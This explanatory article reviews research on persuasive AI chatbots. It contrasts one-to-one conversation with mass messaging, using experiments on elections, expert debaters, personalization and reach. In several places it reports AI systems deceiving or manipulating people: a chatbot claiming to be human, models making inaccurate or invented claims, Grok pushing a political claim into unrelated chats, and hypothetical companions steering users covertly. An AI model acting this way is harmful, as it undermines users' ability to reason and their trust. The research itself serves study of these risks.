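# Persuasive AI and reach: how the risks of one-to-one and mass persuasion differ

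## What reach means for a system that persuades

Persuasive AI is software whose output changes what people believe or do. Today this mostly means chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Such a system can be used for one-to-one persuasion, where it holds a separate exchange with each person and can respond to what that person says. It can also be used for mass persuasion, where many people get the same or nearly the same message, such as an advertisement, a broadcast or a social media post. Reach is the number of people who receive the message or have the conversation. It is separate from how strongly the message moves them, and researchers disagree about which of the two makes a persuasive system more dangerous.

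### Persuasion and manipulation

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, defines persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making in a way the person could in principle resist. This excludes coercion, which takes options away. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasoning, and manipulation, which misrepresents information or exploits biases in how people think. A chatbot that shows a saver that one fund charges lower fees than another is persuading rationally. If it invents a deadline to rush the saver, it is manipulating, even if the fund is a good one.

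The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts the invented deadline in that example as a process harm, because it undermines the saver's ability to reason whatever happens next. An outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation works and leaves the saver worse off.

A chatbot can mislead by choosing only the true facts that favor one side, and Jones and Bergen doubt that any clear line separates this from honest argument. Covert persuasion, in which a system does not disclose that it is arguing for a side, is similarly hard to classify. Its statements may all be accurate, but the listener has no reason to discount them as advocacy.

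Intent is another problem, because ordinary definitions of persuasion require someone who wants to change a mind, and it is unclear whether a language model wants anything. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) therefore drop this requirement and define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, although Google had never meant it to convince anyone of that. Under this definition, a chatbot could persuade a great many users of the same view without anyone having decided that it should.

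### How researchers measure an effect

Someone who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot might have changed it anyway. To rule this out, researchers randomly assign people to receive either the persuasive message or, in a control group, something irrelevant. The two groups should then start out alike, apart from chance differences, so a clear gap between their average answers afterwards is the effect of the message. For people who actually receive the message, this average gap is the effect per exposure.

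In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had some participants watch a video unrelated to immigration. Others had a text conversation with a chatbot, which argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Everyone then rated three immigration policies on five-point scales. The chatbot group averaged 0.363 points higher than the video group. Support for the tuition policy itself was about 13 percentage points higher, so the conversation produced roughly 13 more supporters for every hundred people who had it.

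Many studies report a third unit, the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Dividing an effect by this spread lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. The choice of unit can change how large a result looks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. When they recast one question as a yes-or-no vote, the same conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points.

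"Percentage points" can describe movement on a rating scale or a change in the share of people who hold a view. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 and reported how far the average rating moved. A 10-point effect on that scale could come from everyone moving by 10 points, with hardly anyone switching sides, so it is not comparable with a 10-point change in the share of people who support a policy.

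The measured effect also depends on what the control group gets. Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs a chat on a neutral topic, so they measured the whole effect of the persuasive conversation. The control group in the Google DeepMind study read fixed information cards that already favored one side. Those cards are a small version of a mass message, so the study measures what a conversation adds to slanted text. A result of zero would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards, which may have persuaded many people.

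Studies differ in what they count as being persuaded. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists changes in attitudes, intentions and behavior. Some researchers instead ask people how persuasive a message seems, which is cheaper but much less informative. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model, since perceived and actual persuasiveness rarely correlate. None of these measures distinguishes manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their own measure "persuasive efficacy" because it records that a belief changed, regardless of the methods used.

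### Receiving a message and accepting it

In most of these experiments, the researchers make sure that participants receive the message. Outside experiments, people skip advertisements, ignore texts from strangers and ask chatbots about everyday matters such as what to have for dinner. The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of this problem in his 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In his account, a message has an effect only if a person first receives it and then accepts it.

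Receiving a message, in Zaller's sense, includes understanding it as well as being exposed to it. Magazinnik quotes the two relevant principles in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course. People who are more mentally engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People also resist arguments that conflict with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.

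These principles work against each other, so the people who are easiest to reach are often the hardest to persuade. A voter who follows politics closely will probably see a party's new argument about taxes, recognize which party made it, and reject it if they oppose that party. A voter who pays little attention might have accepted the argument but never hears it.

Before the 1992 book, Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, took the two-step idea from earlier research and extended it to citizens who hear two opposing streams of messages. That version fits an election campaign, where both sides advertise, better than it fits a private conversation with only one advocate. Twenty years after the book, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, judged the core model still sound but concluded that the book had exaggerated how much of public opinion it explains. Some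 of the book's omissions bear directly on persuasion. For example, voters often repeat their party leaders' position in a survey and then give it little weight when they vote, so even acceptance may not lead to action.

Campaigns pay to reach people through advertising, phone banks and door-to-door canvassing, while a general-purpose chatbot can reach its user only when the user starts a conversation. Velez and colleagues point out that whether the user receives a persuasive message then depends on how often a suitable opening comes up and how often the chatbot uses it.

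### Counting the people persuaded

Putting these pieces together gives a rough formula:

people persuaded = people addressed × share who receive the message × effect per exposure × share of the effect that lasts

Reach is the product of the first two terms. For the final result to be a number of people, the effect per exposure has to be the change in the share of people who hold a view, as in the 13 points above. Because the terms multiply, even an extraordinarily persuasive conversation will persuade almost nobody if almost nobody has it. Tappin (2025) bases the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* on the same reasoning, that the impact of digital content depends on how persuasive it is per person and on how many people it reaches.

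Economists have long run a similar calculation in reverse. They start from a change in behavior across a whole population and work back to the effect on those who were exposed. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, uses a version that DellaVigna and Gentzkow published in 2010:

persuasion rate = difference in the share who act ÷ (reach × difference in exposure) ÷ share who would not have acted anyway

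The last division is needed because a message cannot win over people who already agree with it. The result depends heavily on reach, which researchers often have to assume. *Blameocracy* estimates a persuasion rate of 0.94% if the message reached its whole potential audience and about 9.45% if it reached only a tenth of it. The same data are consistent with a weak message that everyone heard or a much stronger one that few people heard.

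The share of a persuasive effect that lasts is meaningful only if we know when it was measured. In the tuition experiment, 57% of the effect remained after five weeks (0.206 of the original 0.363 points). Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months and found that the average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of a one-way message, such as a short article or video clip, can persist for up to a week. Any of these effects could last long enough to help a campaign just before a vote, but not to change a country's opinion permanently.

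The formula is easy to misuse, for example by counting reception twice. Researchers often report the average effect on everyone assigned to get a message, including people who never encountered it. In an eight-week test of a chatbot that slipped arguments into everyday conversations, Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.034 standard deviations when measured this way. After they adjusted for how many people had actually had such a conversation, the estimate was 0.068. Only the adjusted figure should be used with "share who receive the message", because the unadjusted one already includes the people who received nothing.

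The terms in the formula are also not independent. If Zaller is right, the people who receive a political message differ from those who do not in how readily they accept it, so an effect measured on paid volunteers may not carry over to the people a real system reaches. The formula also counts only how many people are persuaded, so a person who changes their mind about a tuition policy counts the same as one who hands their savings to a fraudster.

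### Four arrangements

"One-to-one" describes each exchange, not how many people a system serves. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first developed at Microsoft, holds long private conversations, and Burtell and Woodside report that it had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. They contrast this with celebrity endorsements, which have to be one-to-many because no company can film a separate advertisement for every customer, whereas a chatbot can write a separate message for each one.

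One-to-one persuasion may involve personalization, which means adapting arguments to information the system has about the recipient. Personalization is not required, however, because a chatbot with no such information can still answer a person's objections.

It helps to separate four arrangements that people often discuss together.

| Arrangement | Who sets the aim | Are the messages alike? | Who else can see them? |
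|---|---|---|---|
| A one-user system serving its user's own goal, such as a coach for someone who wants to quit smoking | The user | There is only one recipient | Usually only the company that runs it |
| A campaign's agent holding separate conversations with many voters | The campaign | The wording varies, but the goal is the same | The campaign, if it keeps transcripts; each voter sees one conversation |
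| One message sent to many people | The sender | Yes | Other recipients, and often rivals and journalists |
| A general chatbot whose provider stands behind millions of private conversations | Usually the user, within limits set by the provider, which can add aims of its own | The wording and topics vary, but may lean the same way | The provider, if it keeps records; outsiders can test the chatbot but cannot read users' conversations |

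All four exist in some form. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week.

A chatbot's provider, the company that runs it, sets its training and instructions and can therefore influence all its conversations. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate how a company could steer what millions of users believe. A thousand human canvassers have different opinions and habits, whose effects partly cancel out. Conversations run by one model or one controller can push everyone in the same direction, which is known as correlated influence.

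The purpose of a conversation with an AI can also change without the user noticing. Burtell and Woodside imagine someone asking a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner and hearing about a restaurant that paid to be mentioned. The conversation looks the same as it did the day before, but an advertiser now sets part of its purpose.

There are three main views about where the greatest risk lies. The first is that private conversation is the greater danger, because a system that can answer each person's doubts may persuade that person more than any broadcast could. The second is that harm depends mainly on reach, because audience size varies far more between messages than persuasiveness does. The third is that a widely used chatbot combines both risks, because its provider can alter millions of private conversations with a single change to its instructions.

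## The view that private conversation is the greater danger

Burtell and Woodside set out an early version of this view in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. They argued, in part, that AI systems with a personal connection to each voter could do the job of door-knocking campaigns better and more cheaply, with almost no people involved. Such campaigns need money and volunteers, and they may achieve little.

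They gave several reasons why such a system might out-argue a person. It can produce many replies and send whichever looks most persuasive, much as a politician might choose among speechwriters' drafts. It does not get tired, so it can keep talking to someone whom most people would find exhausting. It can also check in as often as works best, while a doctor who wants a patient to exercise more may see that patient every few months.

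Burtell and Woodside's other main concern was trust. They cite a study in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, soon felt comfortable sharing intimate details, and one user called the chatbot a "wife kind of thing." The company behind the chatbot Xiaoice reported an average of 23 exchanges per session, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Burtell and Woodside feared that someone could later exploit such bonds. In one of their examples, a virtual partner asks its user about a televised political debate and then steers the conversation toward doubts about one candidate. An attack advertisement could raise the same doubts but could not build on what the viewer had just said.

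They also worried about speed. New opinions usually spread as some people persuade others, which takes time. A system that talks to millions of people at once could skip that process and change public opinion before political institutions were ready for it.

Burtell and Woodside also saw reasons for doubt. A chatbot has no face, body language or first-hand experience, so its recommendation of a restaurant is worth less than one from someone who has eaten there. People may distrust machines, or trust them too much. People also tend to conform to those around them, and nobody knew whether they would also conform to an AI in a private conversation.

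Much of this argument was conjecture in 2023. A marketing survey was cited to support the claim that persuasion works best when it is personal. In it, 78% of customers said they were more likely to buy again from companies that personalize. The survey recorded what customers said they liked and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers have since tested most parts of the argument in large experiments, and some have held up much better than others.

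### Conversation against a fixed message

If answering objections helps a chatbot persuade, it should persuade people more in a conversation than through a fixed text on the same subject. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested this with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants needed only two turns to be paid.

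Other participants read a 200-word message written by the same model. A message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message was worth 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.60. Hackenburg and colleagues put the advantage of conversation at 41% for the first model and 52% for the second. (The 41% looks low, since 2.94 is about 48% of 6.1.)

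This supports the view that conversation is more powerful. But a 200-word passage, which anyone could send unchanged to a million people, produced about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. A nine-minute conversation also has room for much more material, so some of the remaining third may come from that material and not from the exchange itself.

Not every experiment has found that dialogue helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic messages from a language model with tailored messages and with interactive exchanges meant to make people think harder about an issue. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic messages. Hackenburg and colleagues, who did find an advantage for dialogue, acknowledge that their result contrasts sharply with those of smaller studies. Their sample is large enough that the advantage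 is hard to dismiss as chance, but it is moderate.

### Voters in three countries

A choice between candidates may be harder to shift than an opinion about a policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe the American experiment in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Lin's team had instructed the chatbot to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to the participant's stated preferences.

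Participants then placed themselves on a 100-point scale running from one candidate to the other. Among 2,306 Americans, those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot ended up 2.9 points away from those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. In the other two countries, some participants got altered versions of the chatbot, such as one told to avoid facts. Among those who got the standard version, the gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so the effect of either chatbot alone would be smaller. The gaps are therefore not comparable with the British results above, where nobody tried to persuade the control group.

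Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote. Canadians who talked to the standard chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to the one supporting Pierre Poilievre. In the United States, the corresponding difference was 3.1 points for Harris and 2.2 for Trump. American voters already knew a lot about both candidates, which may explain why they moved less. A small experiment covered a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. In it, 193 people without extreme views ended up 22.7 points apart depending on which side the chatbot took.

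Even the American effect is large by the standards of political campaigns. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. David Rand, a senior author on both the voter study and the 2025 British study, told Scientific American that the results go against the usual belief that changing people's minds about politics is extremely difficult. Comparisons between separate studies need care, though, because Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was only as persuasive as video advertisements when they tested the two side by side.

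The chatbots were better at persuading opponents than at strengthening supporters' views, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the chatbots did not need to hide their purpose to work.

### Contests with expert persuaders

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI models against people with proven skill at persuasion. Each participant discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. One group had got through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters also chose the policies that everyone argued about.

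| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

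The coaching tool let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose too little to distinguish from chance. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI.

The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the length and speed of a debater's. An unrestricted AI reply averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits cut the AI's lead from 4.1 points to zero. Conversations with the restricted AI had just as many turns, so the unrestricted AI's lead did not come from keeping people talking for longer.

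These contests took place in text, which suits a language model better than a canvasser. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders could not use prepared answers. The results therefore don't settle Burtell and Woodside's point about faces and body language. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better in person or on the phone.

In the last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After talking with either a canvasser or an AI, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is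 real behavior, but it is a much smaller decision than handing over savings or switching one's vote.

None of these effects lasted well. After 5 to 10 months, 1.9 points of the AI's effect on attitudes remained, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The 2025 British study found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after one month, so most of the loss seems to come early.

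### What makes these conversations work

The tie between the slowed-down AI and the debaters suggests that the AI had been winning by saying more, not by reading the other person better. Hackenburg and colleagues think the most important factor is the number of fact-checkable claims, meaning statements someone could look up and verify. The unrestricted AI made about 37 of them per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for it, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

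The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave their models one of eight instructions, each based on a different theory of persuasion. Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, against 8.34 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which encourages people to talk about their experiences, did worse than the bare instruction. Both strategies depend heavily on attention to the individual, so these results count against the original argument.

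Burtell and Woodside's idea of choosing among many drafts worked, at least for weaker models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies and the second model picked one. For open models, whose internal settings anyone can download, this added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the leading commercial models, the gain was only 0.63 points. The full setup needs more than a laptop, however, because the model picking the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o.

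Further training, which developers use to shape a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text, affected persuasiveness more than size did. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add 1.59 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.50 points. OpenAI's ordinary updates had evidently changed the model's persuasiveness, whether or not the company intended it.

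The most persuasive settings also produced more errors. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining every technique they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

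The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The danger is that listeners did not seem to notice when claims were false. In the 2026 contests, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. In a private conversation, the listener may be the only person who can catch the error.

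Slowing the AI down changed the length and speed as well as the number of claims, so the experiment cannot show that the claims alone were responsible. The explanation based on claims also seems to apply to opinions but not to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Instructing the chatbot to give information about the issue worked best for changing opinions and worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

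Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far a version of the chatbot moved opinions and how many signatures it gained. Opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A chatbot that is poor at changing minds could therefore still be good at getting sympathizers to act. Most experiments on AI persuasion would miss this because they measure only opinions.

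### How much tailoring adds

The largest experiments suggest that microtargeting, a form of personalization, adds little to persuasion. Many people who fear private persuasion have microtargeting in mind, and imagine a system that uses someone's age, politics and personality to find the argument that person cannot resist.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalization. In the simplest, they gave the model each participant's initial rating and written explanation. In the other two, they used that information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party, either to train models or to select the most persuasive reply. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an 8.5-point effect, or about 5%. None of the methods added more than one point.

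In the Polish election experiment, Lin and colleagues removed different parts of the chatbot's instructions. With the full instructions, the gap between the two sides was 9.9 points. Telling the chatbot to avoid facts cut the gap by 7.7 points, while removing personalization cut it by only 1.6. However, the true effect of removing personalization could plausibly be anywhere from a 6-point decrease to an increase of nearly 3 points, so this experiment alone cannot rule out a sizable benefit from personalization.

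Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, reported a very different result. They paired people with either GPT-4 or another person for short debates on topics such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. In some debates, one side could see the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that its opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. Without it, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

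An 81.7% increase in odds sounds larger than it is. The published version of the study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), gives nearly the same result in plainer terms, with the personalized GPT-4 the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. In the original data, people who debated it moved toward its side by an average of only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. People who debated another human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, perhaps because arguing for a position made them believe it more.

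Sample size explains part of the disagreement. The study by Salvi and colleagues included 150 debates with the personalized GPT-4, and the true increase in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. Small experiments that find a clear effect often overestimate it. The amount of personal information does not explain the difference, because the 2025 study gave its models more information and found less benefit.

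The length of the replies probably matters too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument for the listener could make a difference. A chatbot that can make 25 claims has less need to choose. It can include arguments that would appeal to a young renter and others that would appeal to a retired homeowner, and each reader can notice the ones that fit. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why more claims persuade more people, although their data cannot confirm it.

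A chatbot may also learn some of what a profile would provide from the conversation itself. If someone says they oppose a new tax because their shop barely breaks even, that is more useful to the chatbot than their age. If the version without personalization can already respond to that reason, adding demographic facts may not help much.

Research on one-way messages is just as divided, judging by three early studies that Salvi and colleagues review. Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's political messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to people's demographics and politics. Simchon and colleagues found a slight benefit from rewriting political advertisements to suit a reader's personality. Matz and colleagues found a clear benefit from tailoring messages across several subjects.

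The researchers' choice of measures and comparisons explains some of this. In one experiment reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants gave higher persuasiveness scores to AI-written messages that matched their political ideology. They also offered more money to politicians who used such messages, but the difference was only about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation in how liberal they were. Persuasiveness scores do not measure whether a message changed anyone's mind. The experiment also compared messages that suited the reader's politics with messages that suited the other side's, which is an easier test than comparing them with a generic message.

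In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), a chatbot that used personal details shifted opinions in its direction 51% of the time, against 32% for a fixed text written by a person. The difference may not be due to personalization, because the chatbot also debated participants and invented statistics, and only 33 people took part. *Tailored Truths* also cites research by Tappin and colleagues in which matching messages to a few demographic traits was 70% more effective than sending everyone the single best message. That gain is relative, so the absolute effect may still be small.

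The largest study should carry the most weight, and its estimate is close to zero. This makes the fear of irresistible tailored messages look exaggerated, at least for political opinions. However, if personal data adds only about 5%, keeping that data away from a campaign would leave its chatbot almost as persuasive. A group that knows nothing about the people it contacts could get nearly the same effect as one with detailed files on them.

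The experiments also tested only one use of personal data, adapting the argument. A campaign could use the same data to decide whom to contact, and a fraudster could use it to find people who are lonely or in debt. Researchers mostly gave their models ordinary facts, such as age, education and party. They did not give a chatbot someone's medical worries or family quarrels and tell it to exploit them, so the results provide little evidence about harm to vulnerable people.

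### What long familiarity might add

Burtell and Woodside's argument about trust is the least tested. In nearly all these experiments, people talked to an unfamiliar system for 15 minutes or less about a subject the researchers had chosen. A companion chatbot may talk to the same person every evening for a year. It could learn which arguments that person has rejected and raise a subject gradually, on days when the person is receptive.

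In the Canadian election experiment, Lin and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Of the characteristics they examined, general trust in AI best predicted how far people's views moved. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the data and did not try to change anyone's level of trust, so it is only tentative evidence that trust itself matters. The result fits Burtell and Woodside's expectation that a trusted system would have more influence.

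Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. The effect might build up if each conversation renews the effect of the last before it fades, or it might shrink as people get used to the arguments or start to recognize attempts to persuade them. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to testing this so far, but their chatbot was not a companion that people had grown attached to.

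The human persuaders in the 2026 contests were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that text messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to friends or family doctors. No one has yet measured whether a chatbot that someone has confided in for years would have the influence of a stranger or of a friend.

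## The view that reach decides the harm

In the 2026 contests between human and AI persuaders, the AI moved opinions a little under three times as far as ordinary participants did. Audience sizes vary much more, since one post may get a few hundred views and another several million. Some researchers therefore think reach matters more than skill at persuasion.

Tappin makes this case in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, which covers digital content in general, including political advertisements, misinformation and AI-written propaganda. Most studies of such content measure only the effect per exposure. According to Tappin, high-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages rarely outdo average ones by nearly as much. An average message with a very large audience will therefore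 usually persuade more people than a highly persuasive message with an average audience.

Suppose a typical post reaches 10,000 people and persuades 1% of them, or 100 people. A post twice as persuasive would persuade 200, while a typical post that reached 50 times as many people would persuade 5,000. To persuade that many without a bigger audience, a post would have to win over half of everyone who saw it. A post can persuade at most 100% of its audience, and less in politics, where many people already agree with the message, but its audience can grow from hundreds to hundreds of millions.

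The idea predates social media. Hornik (2002) argued that exposure predicts the success of public health campaigns better than message quality does. Several well-known American programs, including heart disease projects in Minnesota and Pawtucket, had produced inconsistent results, and Hornik suggested that they had never achieved heavy exposure. Programs that combined many approaches achieved more exposure and showed some evidence of important effects. But they probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison at best suggests that exposure made the difference.

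### How much persuasiveness varies

The argument depends on persuasiveness varying much less than reach, and campaign advertisements are a good test of this. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman, Tappin and colleagues analyzed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the platform's complete archive, so the campaigns could not hold back disappointing results.

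The average advertisement shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races. In 2020 the average shift was 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. After allowing for chance differences between advertisements, Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the effects was about half the average effect, so advertisements were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average. If the effects follow a bell curve, only about one advertisement in 40 would be at least twice as persuasive as average.

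All of these advertisements came from Democratic or other left-leaning campaign organizations that could afford to test them. Political messages as a whole, including clumsy posts by amateurs, probably vary more, but they would have to vary many times more to rival the differences in reach that Tappin describes.

Leading chatbots are also fairly similar in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had four of them argue against people's existing views on immigration and the minimum wage. The least persuasive, Grok 4, raised agreement with its side by 11.8 percentage points, and the most persuasive, Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised it by 18.7.

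Making a message more persuasive on purpose is also hard. Hewitt and colleagues tested many popular theories, such as the idea that negative advertisements work better or that ordinary people make the best messengers. Features that seemed to help in 2018 often failed to help in 2020. Instructions given to chatbots have had similarly inconsistent effects. In the 2025 British study, telling a model to rely on facts and evidence was the most effective instruction. When Chen, Kalla and Le tried this, it appeared to help Claude slightly but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. A campaign can buy a larger audience, but a technique that worked for a different model or in a different election may not make its message more persuasive.

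Persuasiveness still matters to a campaign that has already bought its audience. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign that could produce an advertisement for $15,000 and test it for $2.50 per respondent. They found that the campaign should spend roughly 10% to 13% of its media budget on experiments to find its best advertisement. The richest campaigns gain the most from this testing because they can show the better advertisement to more people.

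Multiplying reach by persuasiveness also assumes that the two are independent, which they may not be. Tucker (2012), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, found that video advertisements with a million more views were on average 10% less persuasive. The pattern held even among people who had not seen the advertisement before, so viewer fatigue does not fully explain it. An advertisement can spread because it is funny or shocking without making anyone want the product. Tucker estimated that the extra views made up for the loss only up to 3 to 4 million views. A large view count can therefore overstate how much a message has persuaded people, although only a much steeper decline would cancel out a hundredfold difference in audience.

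### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen and colleagues applied similar reasoning to chatbots in 2025. They measured how persuasive a chatbot was compared with a video, then estimated what it would cost to get voters to use the chatbot or watch the video.

In their tuition experiment, which had 5,198 participants, one group watched a three-minute video instead of talking to the chatbot. The video showed a teacher describing excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers picked it because it had been very persuasive in earlier research. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to use techniques such as listening actively and acknowledging people's emotions, drawing heavily on training materials for door-to-door canvassers.

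The video and the chatbot moved attitudes by almost the same amount, 0.349 and 0.363 points on the five-point scale, and the two effects faded at about the same rate. The chatbot claimed to be human in half of the conversations, which made no detectable difference.

Three minutes is much longer than a normal political advertisement, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 5,267 people and real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. One advertisement supported lower tuition for immigrants without legal status, another supported letting transgender people use the restroom that matches their gender, and the third opposed a $15 federal minimum wage. This time the chatbot ran on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across the three issues, the advertisements and the chatbot did equally well at increasing the share of people who supported the policy position. On the five-point scale,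 the advertisements were ahead by 0.059 points.

Newer models have since outperformed short videos. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested four more recent chatbots, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, on 12,988 people. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the minimum wage video blank. The researchers had to use the result from the 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

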